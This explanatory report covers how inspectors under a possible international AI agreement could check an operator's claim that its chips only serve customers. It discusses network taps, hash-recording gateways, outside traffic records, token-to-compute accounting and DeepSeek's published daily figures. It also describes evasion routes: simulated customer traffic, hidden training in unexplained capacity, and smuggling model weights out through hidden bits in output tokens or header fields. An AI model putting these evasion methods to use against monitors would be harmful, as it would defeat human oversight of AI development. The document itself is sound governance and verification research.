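# Checking a claimed AI inference service against its user traffic

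## What a claim to serve customers commits an operator to

A large AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. In training, a cluster of specialised chips runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly at each step. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) places fine-tuning between the two, as a stage in which a developer reshapes the behaviour of an existing model. The same chips can do all of these jobs, so a data centre can switch from answering customers to training a new model from one day to the next without the building looking any different.

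Restricting training while leaving inference alone is difficult because a violator can easily claim that its cluster is only serving customers. Technical papers call the party that makes such a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier, but operator and inspector are plainer words for the same roles. A real service produces evidence that an inspector might check, including network traffic, requests that rise and fall with the time of day, and customer payments.

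Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. They handle each request in two stages. In prefill, the model reads the input, and the chips can process many tokens at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) treats the two stages as separate workloads for an inspector to recognise. The balance between them also affects how much data the cluster sends out. For example, a customer who submits a long contract and wants a yes or no answer creates a lot of prefill work but almost no outgoing traffic.

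### Why an agreement might stop training and spare inference

The most detailed draft of such a bargain is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025). It limits training by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 3×10^24 it gives for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of existing models has a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be in a declared facility, where inspectors check how the owner uses it.

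Existing services may continue inside those facilities, and the draft's notes list current versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use. One reason to allow this is that switching chips off prevents violations but also stops every other use, including critical services that may depend on them, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Another is that letting countries keep running chips gives them a reason to join.

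Scher and colleagues also think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. They could accept weaker control over inference because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that just running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. They warn that monitoring would become harder, and might become impossible, as models improved, so anyone negotiating the same bargain later would have to reassess the models available then.

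### Proposals, and no treaty yet

No agreement in force gives inspectors the right to test a claim of this kind. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, still treat an AI treaty as something for the future after a workshop on arms control data in April 2026. They include "cloud API patterns" (the patterns of requests that customers' software sends to a hosted model) among the things a treaty organisation should monitor, but do not explain how to do so.

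Three long surveys provide most of the technical groundwork. Scher and Thiergart catalogue ways to show that known chips are not being used in a large training run, and judge that most of these approaches need years of research first. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checking, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, and acknowledges that many of the technologies do not exist yet.

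Baker and colleagues also supply the most useful map of the problem. They split it into four things an inspector must establish:

- the operator's declared uses of its chips took place as declared;
- those declared uses comply with the rules;
- the operator makes no undeclared large-scale use of its known clusters;
- the operator has no undeclared clusters.

A violator will exploit whichever of these the inspectors check least well, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Evidence from traffic and customers helps to show whether a declared service really ran and whether the cluster had spare capacity for other work. It does not help to detect a secret data centre elsewhere, which is a matter for chip registers and intelligence agencies.

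Customer-based tests have received little separate attention. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals, including the three surveys above, but had no separate entry for comparing a declared service with its customers' requests. The closest entry, know-your-customer checks by firms that provide computing power, appears in two of the eight proposals.

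Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe the closest thing to a traffic test in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Devices on the network lines take a cryptographic fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves the data centre, and the operator must later show that its declared workloads match those fingerprints. They assume that the traffic serves outside customers and do not try to test this. They also note that the scheme makes it harder for an operator to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but does not prevent the work itself.

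### What the operator has to declare

A declaration is the operator's formal statement of what its chips are doing, for which models and for whom. Baker and colleagues would have operators declare the clusters they own and what they use them for, including model weights, usage data and information about how hard the hardware is working, all through technology that keeps the contents confidential. That is enough to check a computation. A test against customer traffic needs some further commitments, and a usable declaration would cover at least the following:

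- Chips: how many, of what type, where, and how they are connected. Scher and colleagues already require a register with these details, updated at least every 90 days.
- Models: which ones the cluster serves, and how many chips serve each. A larger model needs more computing per token, so a token count means little without this.
- Tokens per hour, with input and output listed separately and with a typical daily range. An average alone would hide the nightly lull that many services have.
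- Customers: who they are, how they connect, and what share of the tokens each large one accounts for. Internal inference, meaning use of the model for the operator's own purposes, needs its own line.
- Reserve capacity: how many chips stand idle to cover peaks, breakdowns and maintenance, and when the operator expects to call on them.

By contrast, the bare claim that "this cluster does commercial inference" is consistent with a wide range of traffic. Suppose the cluster has 10,000 chips and an inspector counts one billion output tokens leaving in an hour (the numbers are invented). That count is consistent with the claim, but so are ten million and ten billion. If the inspector finds the figure low, the operator can answer that business is slow, the model is unusually large, customers send long documents and want short answers, or half the chips are in reserve. Each answer may be true,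 and the operator can choose among them after seeing the measurement.

Suppose the operator had declared in advance that 8,000 of the chips serve one named model, that they generate between eight and twelve billion tokens an hour at that time of day, and that the other 2,000 are in reserve. An output of one billion tokens an hour would then clearly fall short of the declaration, and the operator would have to explain why.

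The token count in this example is an observable, meaning something a real service produces that someone other than the operator can measure or confirm. Many observables are in boundary traffic, the data passing between the data centre and the outside world. Engineers call this "north-south" traffic and divide it into ingress (coming in) and egress (going out). Internal or "east-west" traffic, between machines in the same building, is another possible source. Other observables are found outside network traffic, such as a customer's own record of what it asked for and paid. A consistency test derives an expected range for an observable from the declaration and compares it with what the inspector finds.

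### Other ways to check the same chips

Much of the research examines the machines rather than the customers. One approach classifies workloads from physical signals such as power draw. In tests on a single chip running a small model, Kimpson flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing hidden training. Scher and Thiergart worry that a determined state could defeat many such methods, perhaps by disguising training as inference and accepting a 20% slowdown. They expect better results if inspectors can first record the signals of approved work while reviewing the code.

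Another approach is to cap the bandwidth between machines to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange gradients, the numerical corrections to the weights, which take up far more bandwidth than text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside. The slow links could carry inference tokens but not gradients. If the cap works, it hardly matters whether the customers are real. But new training methods might need less communication, and the limits may rule out services that handle images or video.

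In recomputation, inspectors rerun a sample of recorded requests on machines both sides trust and check whether the declared model gives the recorded answers. A match is strong evidence about the computation, though the operator has to expose its code and model weights, some of its most sensitive information, to the trusted facility. A match is no evidence about who wanted the answer, because the answers would also match if the operator's own script had sent the request.

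Consistency tests are useful mainly because they address that gap by checking whether anyone outside the operator needed the computing. They give only an indirect view of what happens on the chips, so they seem unlikely to replace the other approaches. They seem better suited to catching an operator whose business looks wrong even though its machines look right.

### The argument in five premises

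Suppose the tests come out well. To get from there to the conclusion that the cluster is doing no forbidden training, an inspector has to rely on five premises:

1. A real service of the claimed size leaves predictable traces.
2. Inspectors can measure those traces without relying on the operator.
3. The traces account for nearly all of the cluster's computing.
4. The traces come from real outside demand.
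5. Computing that serves customers does not itself further forbidden training.

The prediction will always be a range, because identical chips running the same model generate more tokens per hour when they process many requests together than when they process a few quickly. An operator can therefore have honest reasons for a figure almost anywhere in a wide range, and a wider range leaves more room for hidden work.

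What inspectors can measure depends on how much access they have. Scher and colleagues compare data centres with the missile factories under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, where inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving the site but could not go inside. They think the equivalent for a data centre, monitoring its power, heat and network bandwidth from the perimeter, would give only "some clues". For reasonable assurance, they want some combination of stronger measures, such as cameras, on-site inspectors and mechanisms in the chips.

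The requirement that the traces cover nearly all the computing rests on an idea that Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that an operator can show it did not carry out a forbidden run by proving what all its workloads were and that together they add up to the full capacity of its data centres. Any computing that the verified service does not account for is therefore unexplained.

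A claim that customer traffic explains "nearly all" of a cluster's computing has no fixed meaning until the agreement sets a threshold. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s at half their peak speed reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would finish in 28 hours, and 5% of the cluster, 500 chips, would need a little over three weeks, assuming they work together as efficiently. If traffic explains 95% of the computing, the remaining 5% is therefore enough for a serious violation every month under their draft. Baker and colleagues aim only at uses of thousands of chips over several months, so the same 500 chips would not count as large-scale by their standard.

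A claim to serve customers implies outside demand, which a test of the machines cannot confirm. Independent customers decide for themselves whether to send requests, and they keep records that the operator does not control. Simulated traffic, created to make a cluster look as if it had such customers, can cross the same cables and exercise the same model. Opening an account and trying the service does not help much either. Baker and colleagues observe that this would not reveal large deployments that are closed to the public, and that a dishonest operator might recognise the test. A working account also does not show how many other people have one.

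The last premise concerns what the agreement forbids, so better measurement would not make it hold. A model's answers can be used to train another model, so a cluster that does only inference for genuine paying customers could still supply an important input to a forbidden training run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart chose large training runs as their target partly because the target is clear, and they expected substantial future danger from inference and from further training of finished models. Harack and colleagues add that models which reason at length before answering may have made inference a larger share of the computing that matters. If an agreement bans only training above a threshold, most customer service probably satisfies this premise, but the premise becomes weaker as the ban becomes broader.

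### Why failing a test tells more than passing one

Harack and colleagues describe a general asymmetry in verification. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take large quantities of evidence of various kinds. An inspector checking the claim "we serve customers" also wants to know that the cluster does nothing forbidden, which is a negative and so the harder kind of claim to prove. An operator could pass a test with an honest service, with a smaller service plus hidden training, or with good simulated traffic.

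Suppose, for illustration, that an honest service passes a given test 95% of the time, and a violator who has put some effort into a cover story passes half the time. A failure is then ten times as likely from the violator as from the honest operator (50% against 5%), while a pass is less than twice as likely from the honest operator as from the violator (95% against 50%). Repeated passes add less evidence than they would if the results were independent, because a violator whose simulation is good enough to pass once will usually keep passing that month. If the results were independent, ten passes in a row would favour honesty by about 600 to one.

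The asymmetry depends on honest services rarely failing. If the declared ranges are too tight for a business with unpredictable customers, failures will be common and will mean little. A failure also shows only that the declaration was wrong as the operator wrote it. For example, a start-up that rented 10,000 chips and found no buyers would fail badly without having trained anything.

The finite number of chips helps the inspector. Harack and colleagues note that the more of a known quantity of computing an operator can fully account for, the smaller any prohibited activity can be, so a pass based on solid accounting at least limits the size of any violation. For results that remain ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly burdensome responses, from a request for clarification to focused investigations, more intrusive checks and temporary pauses. Scher and colleagues' draft is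 stricter, requiring a set of chips to be switched off until the available methods can give enough assurance about it.

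## Where inspectors can measure traffic without relying on the operator

The second premise was that inspectors can measure a service's traces without relying on the operator. For network traffic, whether they can depends heavily on where they measure. The same request looks different on a customer's internet connection than it does on the cable into the data centre.

### One request, from the customer to the chips and back

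Suppose a customer in Lyon types a question into a chatbot. Their laptop splits the message into packets, small blocks of data that each carry a header with the sender's and receiver's network addresses. It encrypts the contents with TLS, the standard protection for websites, but the addresses stay readable because the network needs them for delivery. The customer's internet provider can therefore record who contacted which service, when, and how much data went each way, but it cannot read the question.

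Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, recorded nearly 10,000 AI sessions on the user's side of the connection, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen. They identified four stages in unencrypted traffic on their own server: a handshake that sets up the connection, the upload of the prompt, a nearly silent wait, and the response. Encrypted sessions with the commercial services had the same structure, so an outsider can often recognise the structure of an AI request without reading its contents. Counting requests is harder. When software contacted the provider directly, each session used one connection with clearly separated stages, but the chatbot's web page opened several connections at once and exchanged extra data for the same prompt.

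The packets next reach the provider's front end, a group of servers, often spread over many cities, that accept customers' connections and pass the requests on. TLS encryption usually ends here, so software at the front end can read the customer's address, account and question together. No other point on the route offers such a full view, but the operator or its contractor runs the front end.

The front end then opens a separate connection to a data centre, which may be on another continent. At the building's boundary, the headers list the front end as the sender and no longer include the address in Lyon. A gateway inside passes the request to a machine, the chips run prefill and decode, and the answer returns by the same route.

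Even next to the machine, user requests share the link with other data. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* lists administrators' remote sessions, file transfers, job scheduling and other customers' traffic. A monitoring device there would record all of this as a single stream of bytes, and someone would have to reconstruct the individual requests later.

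### Why the boundary is the cheapest place for a tap

A network tap copies the traffic on a line without interrupting it. A passive tap is an optical splitter, made of fused glass fibres that send a small share of the light (perhaps 5% or 10%) to a monitor. An active tap receives and resends each packet, which adds a short delay and lets the device alter packets. Copper cables, common over short distances inside racks, need an active tap because electrical signals are harder to split.

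All traffic into or out of the building must cross its boundary, usually on a few fibres, and the volume there is small. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (last updated in April 2026), Cankaya considers a unit of 256 Nvidia chips serving a language model. Its outside traffic is less than one gigabit per second, which a cheap network card can handle. The links that join the unit to others for training can carry about 205 terabits per second, more than 200,000 times as much.

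For a data centre with 200,000 chips, Cankaya expects about 600 gigabits per second of customer traffic and multiplies by 100 to allow for everything else that crosses the boundary. Handling that traffic would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000. Colossus 1, an xAI data centre built from the same type of unit, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add slightly under 0.01% to the cost. Cankaya estimates that taps on the internal compute links would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the facility, and expects inspectors to examine only random samples there because the full traffic is too large to keep.

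These prices cover only materials. Development, guards and inspectors' salaries could easily cost more than the taps. The factor of 100 is also an assumption. Cankaya's system overview lists the real make-up of boundary traffic as an open question, and a company that regularly copies training data or whole models between sites might exceed that factor. But even if the estimate were ten times too low, the hardware would cost only about 0.1% as much as the building, so the conclusion that the boundary is cheap to monitor seems fairly safe.

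Financial exchanges already do something similar. According to a case study by the equipment maker Arista, the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse installed 60 of Arista's devices in a Frankfurt data centre over six months. The devices capture every packet that enters or leaves the network to which traders connect, and record its arrival time to within a nanosecond. The exchange's own staff confirm the scale. *Understanding an ultra-fast market through ultra-accurate time synchronization* (Lohr and Neusüß, 2019) describes passive taps with more than 500 capture ports, and the slides for *The White Rabbit Story at Deutsche Börse* (Sauthoff, 2024) state that the exchange still captures all network traffic for monitoring.

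This is good evidence that complete capture works technically, at least on the 10-gigabit lines Arista describes. It is weaker evidence for arms control, because Deutsche Börse taps its own network in a building where it controls access to the equipment. An inspector would be tapping the network of an operator that may want the device to fail.

### A gateway that neither side has to trust

The fingerprinting scheme by Cankaya and colleagues (June 2026) is an attempt to deal with that problem. The operator worries that the inspector's device will leak customer data or model weights, and the inspector worries that the operator will tamper with it. Their proposed gateway works as follows:

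1. The operator routes every link between the chips and the outside world through the gateway. In the usual layout, the gateway sits just inside the point where the facility decrypts incoming traffic.
2. The gateway overwrites header fields that someone could use to carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule (which also blurs some of the timing evidence that other tests use).
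3. For each group of packets, it computes a hash, a short string of digits that acts as a fingerprint of the contents. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data, and changing one character of the data changes the hash.
4. Only the hashes go to the inspector, over a separate fibre. Both sides note the time at which each one arrives.
5. The operator keeps the contents, along with a record of which requests and answers went into each hash.
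6. At any later date, the inspector can pick a hash and demand the data behind it. The operator supplies the data to a secure facility, which checks that they produce the same hash and then tests the answer by recomputation.

A single hash will often cover packets from more than one request. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a hash that covers 150 packets, each containing one token. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator therefore has to supply both answers when the inspector challenges that hash.

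If 100,000 chips produced text at full speed all year, with very wasteful formatting, storing the contents of the traffic would take an estimated 1,260 petabytes. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

Each side checks the other's equipment with optical splitters. The operator copies the signal on the fibre that carries the hashes, recomputes the hashes from its own data, and confirms that nothing else is going out. It also runs a small device that re-sends the hashes at its own pace, to remove any message hidden in their timing or in the light itself. The inspector has a splitter after that device to confirm that the operator has not changed the hashes. Both parties contribute to the random numbers for the header fields. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. Both parties have to trust the splitters,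 which are simple pieces of glass that either side can examine under a microscope.

For a test of customer traffic, the main benefit is that the operator cannot fabricate matching records after it receives a challenge. If the inspector asks in June about traffic from March, records written in June would not match the March hashes. Any simulated traffic would have had to cross the boundary in March. Each hash covers an agreed amount of data, so the hashes also give the inspector a rough measure of volume.

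The gateway's hashes reveal much less about who the customers are, because they cover the contents of packets and leave out the connection details, including the addresses. Cankaya's note on taps describes a version that also logs the headers, which would roughly triple the storage the inspector needs.

#### What engineers have tested so far

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the complete design on real hardware. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, but they expect a cluster of 100,000 chips to send out up to 320 gigabits per second. They argue that the individual parts are well established and that a small demonstration would be cheap.

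The engineering firm Amodo has tested one of those parts. In its *Network Traffic Hashing*, a server with a 32-core processor kept up with a link of nearly 400 gigabits per second when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, a normal size, but fell behind with the smallest packets. A specialised network processor from Nvidia reached only about 162 gigabits per second. Amodo did not test programmable chips of the kind Cankaya and colleagues favour, and left them for later work.

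Even the successful result does not transfer directly to the gateway. Both of the fast hashing methods use a secret key, and neither is built to resist someone who has it. In the gateway design, the operator needs the key because it has to recompute the hashes. BLAKE3, the one method tested that needs no key, reached full speed only with packets of 9,000 bytes. Faster hardware may well solve this, but problems like this appear only when engineers put the parts together.

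Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes a pilot under construction, with network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot could measure how often equipment produces a mismatch when its operator is honest. Cankaya's system overview points out that a failed hash doesn't reveal its cause, which might be cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray. Until someone measures the normal failure rate, an inspector will not know how seriously to take a single failure.

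### Encryption ends too early for a customer check

The gateway is designed to show what went in and out of a building, but a customer test also requires identifying who was at the other end. A customer's connection usually stops at the front end, so a tap on the data centre may record only traffic between the company's own machines.

Accounts differ on whether the contents of those packets would be readable at the tap. In a note on taps, Cankaya expects boundary traffic to be plain text in many cases, since TLS has already ended. Cankaya and colleagues instead expect the company to have encrypted it again with its internal protocols, so that it is unreadable until the facility decrypts it inside. Practice probably varies between companies. In both cases, the sender's address belongs to the company.

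Suppose ten million people use a service through 40 front-end sites. The data centre receives all their requests from those sites. If a program at one of the sites generated questions automatically, its requests would come from the same addresses and in the same format as users' requests. An inspector at the data centre's boundary could therefore measure the total traffic accurately and still not know how much of it came from people.

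One possible remedy is for the front end to write the customer's address into each request before passing it on, as many web services already do. The gateway would then hash the address along with everything else. Because the operator's software writes the address, the inspector would be recording the operator's claim. But the operator could not change that claim afterwards, and the inspector could check a sample of addresses and times against records held by customers or their internet providers.

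Inspectors could also put taps at the front ends, where the customers' real addresses are visible. This would be a much bigger job than tapping one building, because the sites may be in dozens of countries and some may belong to a content delivery network, a company that runs front-end servers for many unrelated websites. Cankaya notes that inspectors who tap the facility boundary can ignore the complicated infrastructure between the data centre and its users. A customer test has to account for that infrastructure, which the estimate of 0.01% does not include.

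### Hidden links, private data and encrypted work

Measurements at the boundary capture all traffic only if the building has no other connection. Cankaya's system overview proposes that the parties continuously monitor who enters, which devices they touch, the taps' cabling and the outer perimeter, and use sensors to detect suspicious radio or sound signals. Cankaya and colleagues also list power lines and heat as possible channels, but leave the physical monitoring to others.

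An undeclared cable would not help an operator whose declared service has too little traffic, because it would add no traffic to the tapped lines. It would help the operator send a secretly trained model out of the building. The operator might also be able to do this over the tapped lines. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, even when inspectors recompute the answers, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each output token. For 200,000 chips at full output, this is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They describe this as a worst case and expect it to shrink as engineers learn to make a model's answers exactly repeatable.

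Sending only hashes protects most confidential data, but not if each hash covers a packet with a single token. An inspector could then hash every token in the model's vocabulary (around 200,000) and recover the text by matching hashes. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing about 100 packets together, which makes guessing impractical.

Customers' privacy could be a harder problem. The operator has to keep every question and answer for as long as the agreement requires, in case the inspector asks for them. Many services that advertise privacy promise to keep no logs and delete data immediately. Under this scheme, they would have to break that promise or fail the inspector's challenges. Cankaya expects the legal position on storing the data to vary from case to case.

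Ordinary encryption inside the data centre is manageable because the operator holds the keys and can store them, then hand them to the secure facility after the session ends. Trusted execution environments are harder to deal with. These are sealed areas of a chip that hide both the data and the keys from whoever owns the machine. If the chip discards the keys after each session, even an honest operator cannot decrypt the record later, and inspectors would have only the size and timing of the traffic. Cankaya suggests either requiring unencrypted traffic on the tapped links or building active taps that sit in the middle of the encrypted connection. Active taps would add complexity and probably cause some slowdown. Most current AI systems do not encrypt the links between their chips, but Nvidia plans to make this kind of protection more widely available.

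### Vantage points outside the operator's control

Since the operator's buildings are poor places to observe customers, an inspector might look for records that other organisations already hold.

| Vantage point | What it can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Which subscribers contacted the service, when, and how much data passed | Covers only its own subscribers |
| Internet exchange point (where networks hand traffic to each other) | Traffic between the service and many networks | Misses private links between large companies |
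| Published traffic rankings | Whether a service is roughly as popular as it claims | Usually give an order, with no count of requests |
| Customers' own devices | Exact times and sizes for known requests | Covers only people who take part |

None of these would identify the cluster that did the work. A provider in Lyon can record traffic to the front end, which may forward the request to any of several data centres. *Edge-First Language Model Inference* (2025) reports network delays to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity from about 48 milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds, depending on the service and the user's region. It notes that delivery networks can shorten the route but the main computing still happens at remote sites. Outside records are therefore best suited to checking a company's total. If an operator declares a token count for each data centre, the sum should roughly fit the traffic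 between its front ends and the outside world.

That comparison will often miss traffic from large business customers. A firm that rents servers from the same cloud company may send its requests over that company's private network, bypassing internet providers and exchange points. If a service sells mainly to such firms, the traffic measured from outside could be far below the true total.

The measurements published in 2025 and 2026 come mainly from users' devices, and are more useful for recognising AI traffic than for counting a provider's customers. Nguyen and colleagues cite a network-wide estimate that 74% of AI traffic flows down to users, but in their own sessions the share ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the stage of the exchange and on whether it involved text, images or code. An internet provider therefore could not identify AI services by a fixed ratio. It could not rely on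 volume either. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (2025) estimated that the traffic per prompt for several popular open models is comparable with that of email and web browsing. The most practical approach is probably to start from the front-end addresses, which the operator would have to declare.

Web trackers and internet-wide scans might fill small gaps. Many websites send data about their visitors to advertising and analytics companies, which gives those companies a record of real visits. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) audited 42 AI chat platforms for leaks of this kind. But the operator decides which trackers to install, and trackers miss business customers' software because it never loads the web page. Researchers can also scan the whole internet for model servers that respond to requests from anyone, as *Ollama in the Wild* (2026)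 did over about a year for servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. A scan shows that a server exists but little about who uses it, and a commercial cluster behind a front end would normally not respond at all.

How independent these records are depends on the country. Cankaya assumes that, in the worst case, the operator is a government acting together with all of its domestic companies. Records from its internet providers, exchange points and analytics firms would then be little more reliable than the operator's own. Foreign providers would still be independent, so inspectors could check a claim to serve customers in Brazil or Germany with companies there. If the service sells only at home, inspectors might have almost no outside record of its traffic to compare with the declaration.

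## How much traffic and computing the claimed service should account for

A tap at the data centre's boundary counts bytes, the operator's declaration lists tokens, and the agreement limits computing. To compare these quantities, an inspector has to convert bytes into tokens and then tokens into computing. Two of the five premises depend on these conversions: that a service of the claimed size leaves predictable traces, and that those traces account for nearly all of the cluster's computing.

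Converting bytes to tokens is imprecise, but an inspector can correct many of the errors by examining samples of the traffic. Converting tokens to computing is a bigger problem. For the one service examined in detail below, two reasonable methods give estimates that differ by about a third of the cluster.

### From tokens to bytes

The 256-chip unit in Cankaya's tap estimate shows how traffic relates to tokens. It has 32 servers with eight chips each. Cankaya assigns six servers to prefill and 26 to decode, roughly the ratio that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses. The estimate assumes each decode server matches DeepSeek's published speed of 14,800 output tokens per second, so the unit generates about 385,000 tokens per second.

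Many services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model has written it. In OpenAI's streaming format, every token travels in its own package with an identifier, a timestamp, the model's name and other labels. Cankaya's example package uses 228 characters to send the single word "Hello". If we round up to 250 bytes per token, the whole unit sends 96 megabytes per second, or 0.77 gigabits per second.

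Text makes up less than 2% of the 0.77 gigabits per second, and the rest is packaging. English averages about four characters per token, at one byte per character, so the same answers without packaging would come to about 12 megabits per second.

Suppose an inspector records 12 megabits per second leaving such a unit. The unit might be fully busy and sending each answer as one block of plain text, or it might be streaming in OpenAI's format and using less than 2% of its capacity. Both would be normal ways to run a service, and the inspector could not tell from the byte count which one was happening.

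Other details widen the range. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) allows only two bytes per token because it assumes the operator compresses the text. Chinese characters, however, take three bytes each in the standard encoding. Cankaya also treats the 0.77 gigabits as a minimum for a fully used unit, excluding other boundary traffic.

Bytes are therefore a loose measure, useful mainly for catching very large discrepancies. Tokens are a better measure, and the gateway described in the previous section could be used to count them. An inspector could challenge a random sample of hashes and have the secure facility count the tokens in the data that was hashed. The inspector could then use the sample's average number of bytes per token to estimate the total number of tokens from the total volume of traffic. The operator would also have to declare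 each model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, because tokenisers differ in how many tokens they produce from the same text.

### Images, video, hidden reasoning and cached input

Services that handle images need their own conversion. In Cankaya's experiments, a fast image generator on H100 chips produced about 300 times as much output data per chip-hour as a language model. Image inputs are also large. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a company's design for limiting the traffic of groups of chips, estimates 50 to 150 bytes per token for image-heavy input, compared with four for text. At that rate, a rack of 72 chips running a very large model would receive 30 to 60 megabytes of input per second instead of 1.8.

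An AI research tool produced those estimates, and the design is untested, so they are only a guide to scale. But they show that a limit in bytes would leave a lot of room. Lucid Computing recommends capping the rack's traffic at 125 megabytes per second in each direction, to allow at least twice what the heaviest legitimate mix of requests would need. That cap is about 70 times the raw text input of a fully busy rack.

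Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured how much traffic different media produce. They connected two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and recorded the traffic between them while running a text model, an image generator and a video generator. All three stayed below one megabyte per second. With one request every two seconds, text summarisation stayed well below that level, while the image generator reached about 700 kilobytes per second in bursts. Video produced less traffic than images, even though video files are large, because the chips took much longer to compute each clip.

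These were small models on four chips, and the traffic passed between machines inside the cluster, so the figures do not apply directly to traffic crossing the boundary of a large data centre. The comparison between media is still useful, because an operator that moved half its chips from images to text could lose much of its traffic while keeping every chip busy. A declaration would therefore need separate figures for each kind of service.

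Hidden reasoning is harder for an inspector to account for. Some models write long working notes before they answer, and the provider may keep those notes inside the data centre. For example, a model might write 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer (the numbers are invented). The chips would have generated 5,300 tokens, but a tap would capture only the 300 in the answer. An inspector who ignored the reasoning would conclude that about 94% of the decode work was unexplained.

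The operator could declare the hidden tokens, but then the inspector would be relying on the operator's count. The secure facility can check that count by rerunning the same request through the declared model, which should produce similar notes of a similar length. If a provider bills customers for hidden tokens, the customers' invoices give a second count.

Cached input causes the opposite error. Each time a user adds a message to a conversation, the software usually resends the whole conversation. The service can store and reuse the results of earlier prefill work, which saves most of the computing for the repeated text. The repeated text still crosses the boundary, so a tap counts it in full. An inspector who treated all input as new would therefore overestimate how much computing the service did.

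### From tokens to computing

The second conversion puts numbers on the compute accounting that Baker and colleagues propose. For a cluster that serves a language model, the part left over is:

unexplained compute = 1 − (verified tokens × cost per token) ÷ capacity

A cluster's capacity is the total machine time available, and each token takes some of that time to process. Suppose a cluster has 100 servers that can each write 10,000 tokens per second. Each token takes one ten-thousandth of a second of a server's time, and the cluster could write a million tokens per second. If inspectors verify 800,000 tokens per second, 20% of the cluster's capacity is unexplained. In practice, the machine time per token must be estimated separately for input and output, because a server can read several times faster than it can write.

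*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an example of the deception this calculation should catch. A developer with its own data centre claims to use 80% of its computing for inference and 20% for training, but is using the whole facility for one large training run. Ordinary records of chips and tasks might not reveal this. But running inference on 80% of a large data centre should produce an enormous number of tokens. If inspectors could verify almost none of them, close to 100% of the computing would be unexplained, rather than the 20% declared as training.

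Capacity is the easiest part of the formula to establish. The chip register gives the number of chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest that electricity meters on the supply to each server could confirm how many hours the chips ran. The number of verified tokens comes from the boundary traffic, corrected for hidden reasoning and cached input. The computing needed per token is the hardest part to establish, because it depends on the model, the chips, the software and how the operator runs the service.

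The work an operator declares should match the work its chips do more closely for inference than for training. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 operations might take 1.5 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues note that inference normally involves no such repetition.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume the operator's chips are highly efficient. Otherwise, an operator that beat the assumed efficiency could finish its declared work early and use the remaining time for something else. They acknowledge that, under this assumption, an honest operator with less efficient chips may be unable to account for all of its computing.

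### DeepSeek's published day

DeepSeek published an unusually complete set of figures for 24 hours of its service at the end of February 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025) reproduced them. They cover all requests from the company's website, its app and its API, the interface that customers' software uses:

- 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion (56.3%) were already in the cache;
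- 168 billion output tokens;
- an average of 226.75 servers in use, with a peak of 278, each containing eight Nvidia H800 chips;
- an average speed per server of about 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill, including cached tokens, or 14,800 output tokens per second in decode.

At 73,700 tokens per second, one server reads about 6.4 billion tokens a day, so the input would need 95.5 servers. At 14,800 tokens per second, one server writes about 1.3 billion tokens a day, so the output would need 131.4 servers. The total is 226.9 servers, almost exactly the published average, so the traffic accounts for all the servers.

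This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the figures come from DeepSeek, which may well have calculated its average speeds by dividing its token counts by its server time. If so, the totals had to match regardless of what the servers were doing. A dishonest operator that overstated the computing needed for each token could publish figures that matched just as well.

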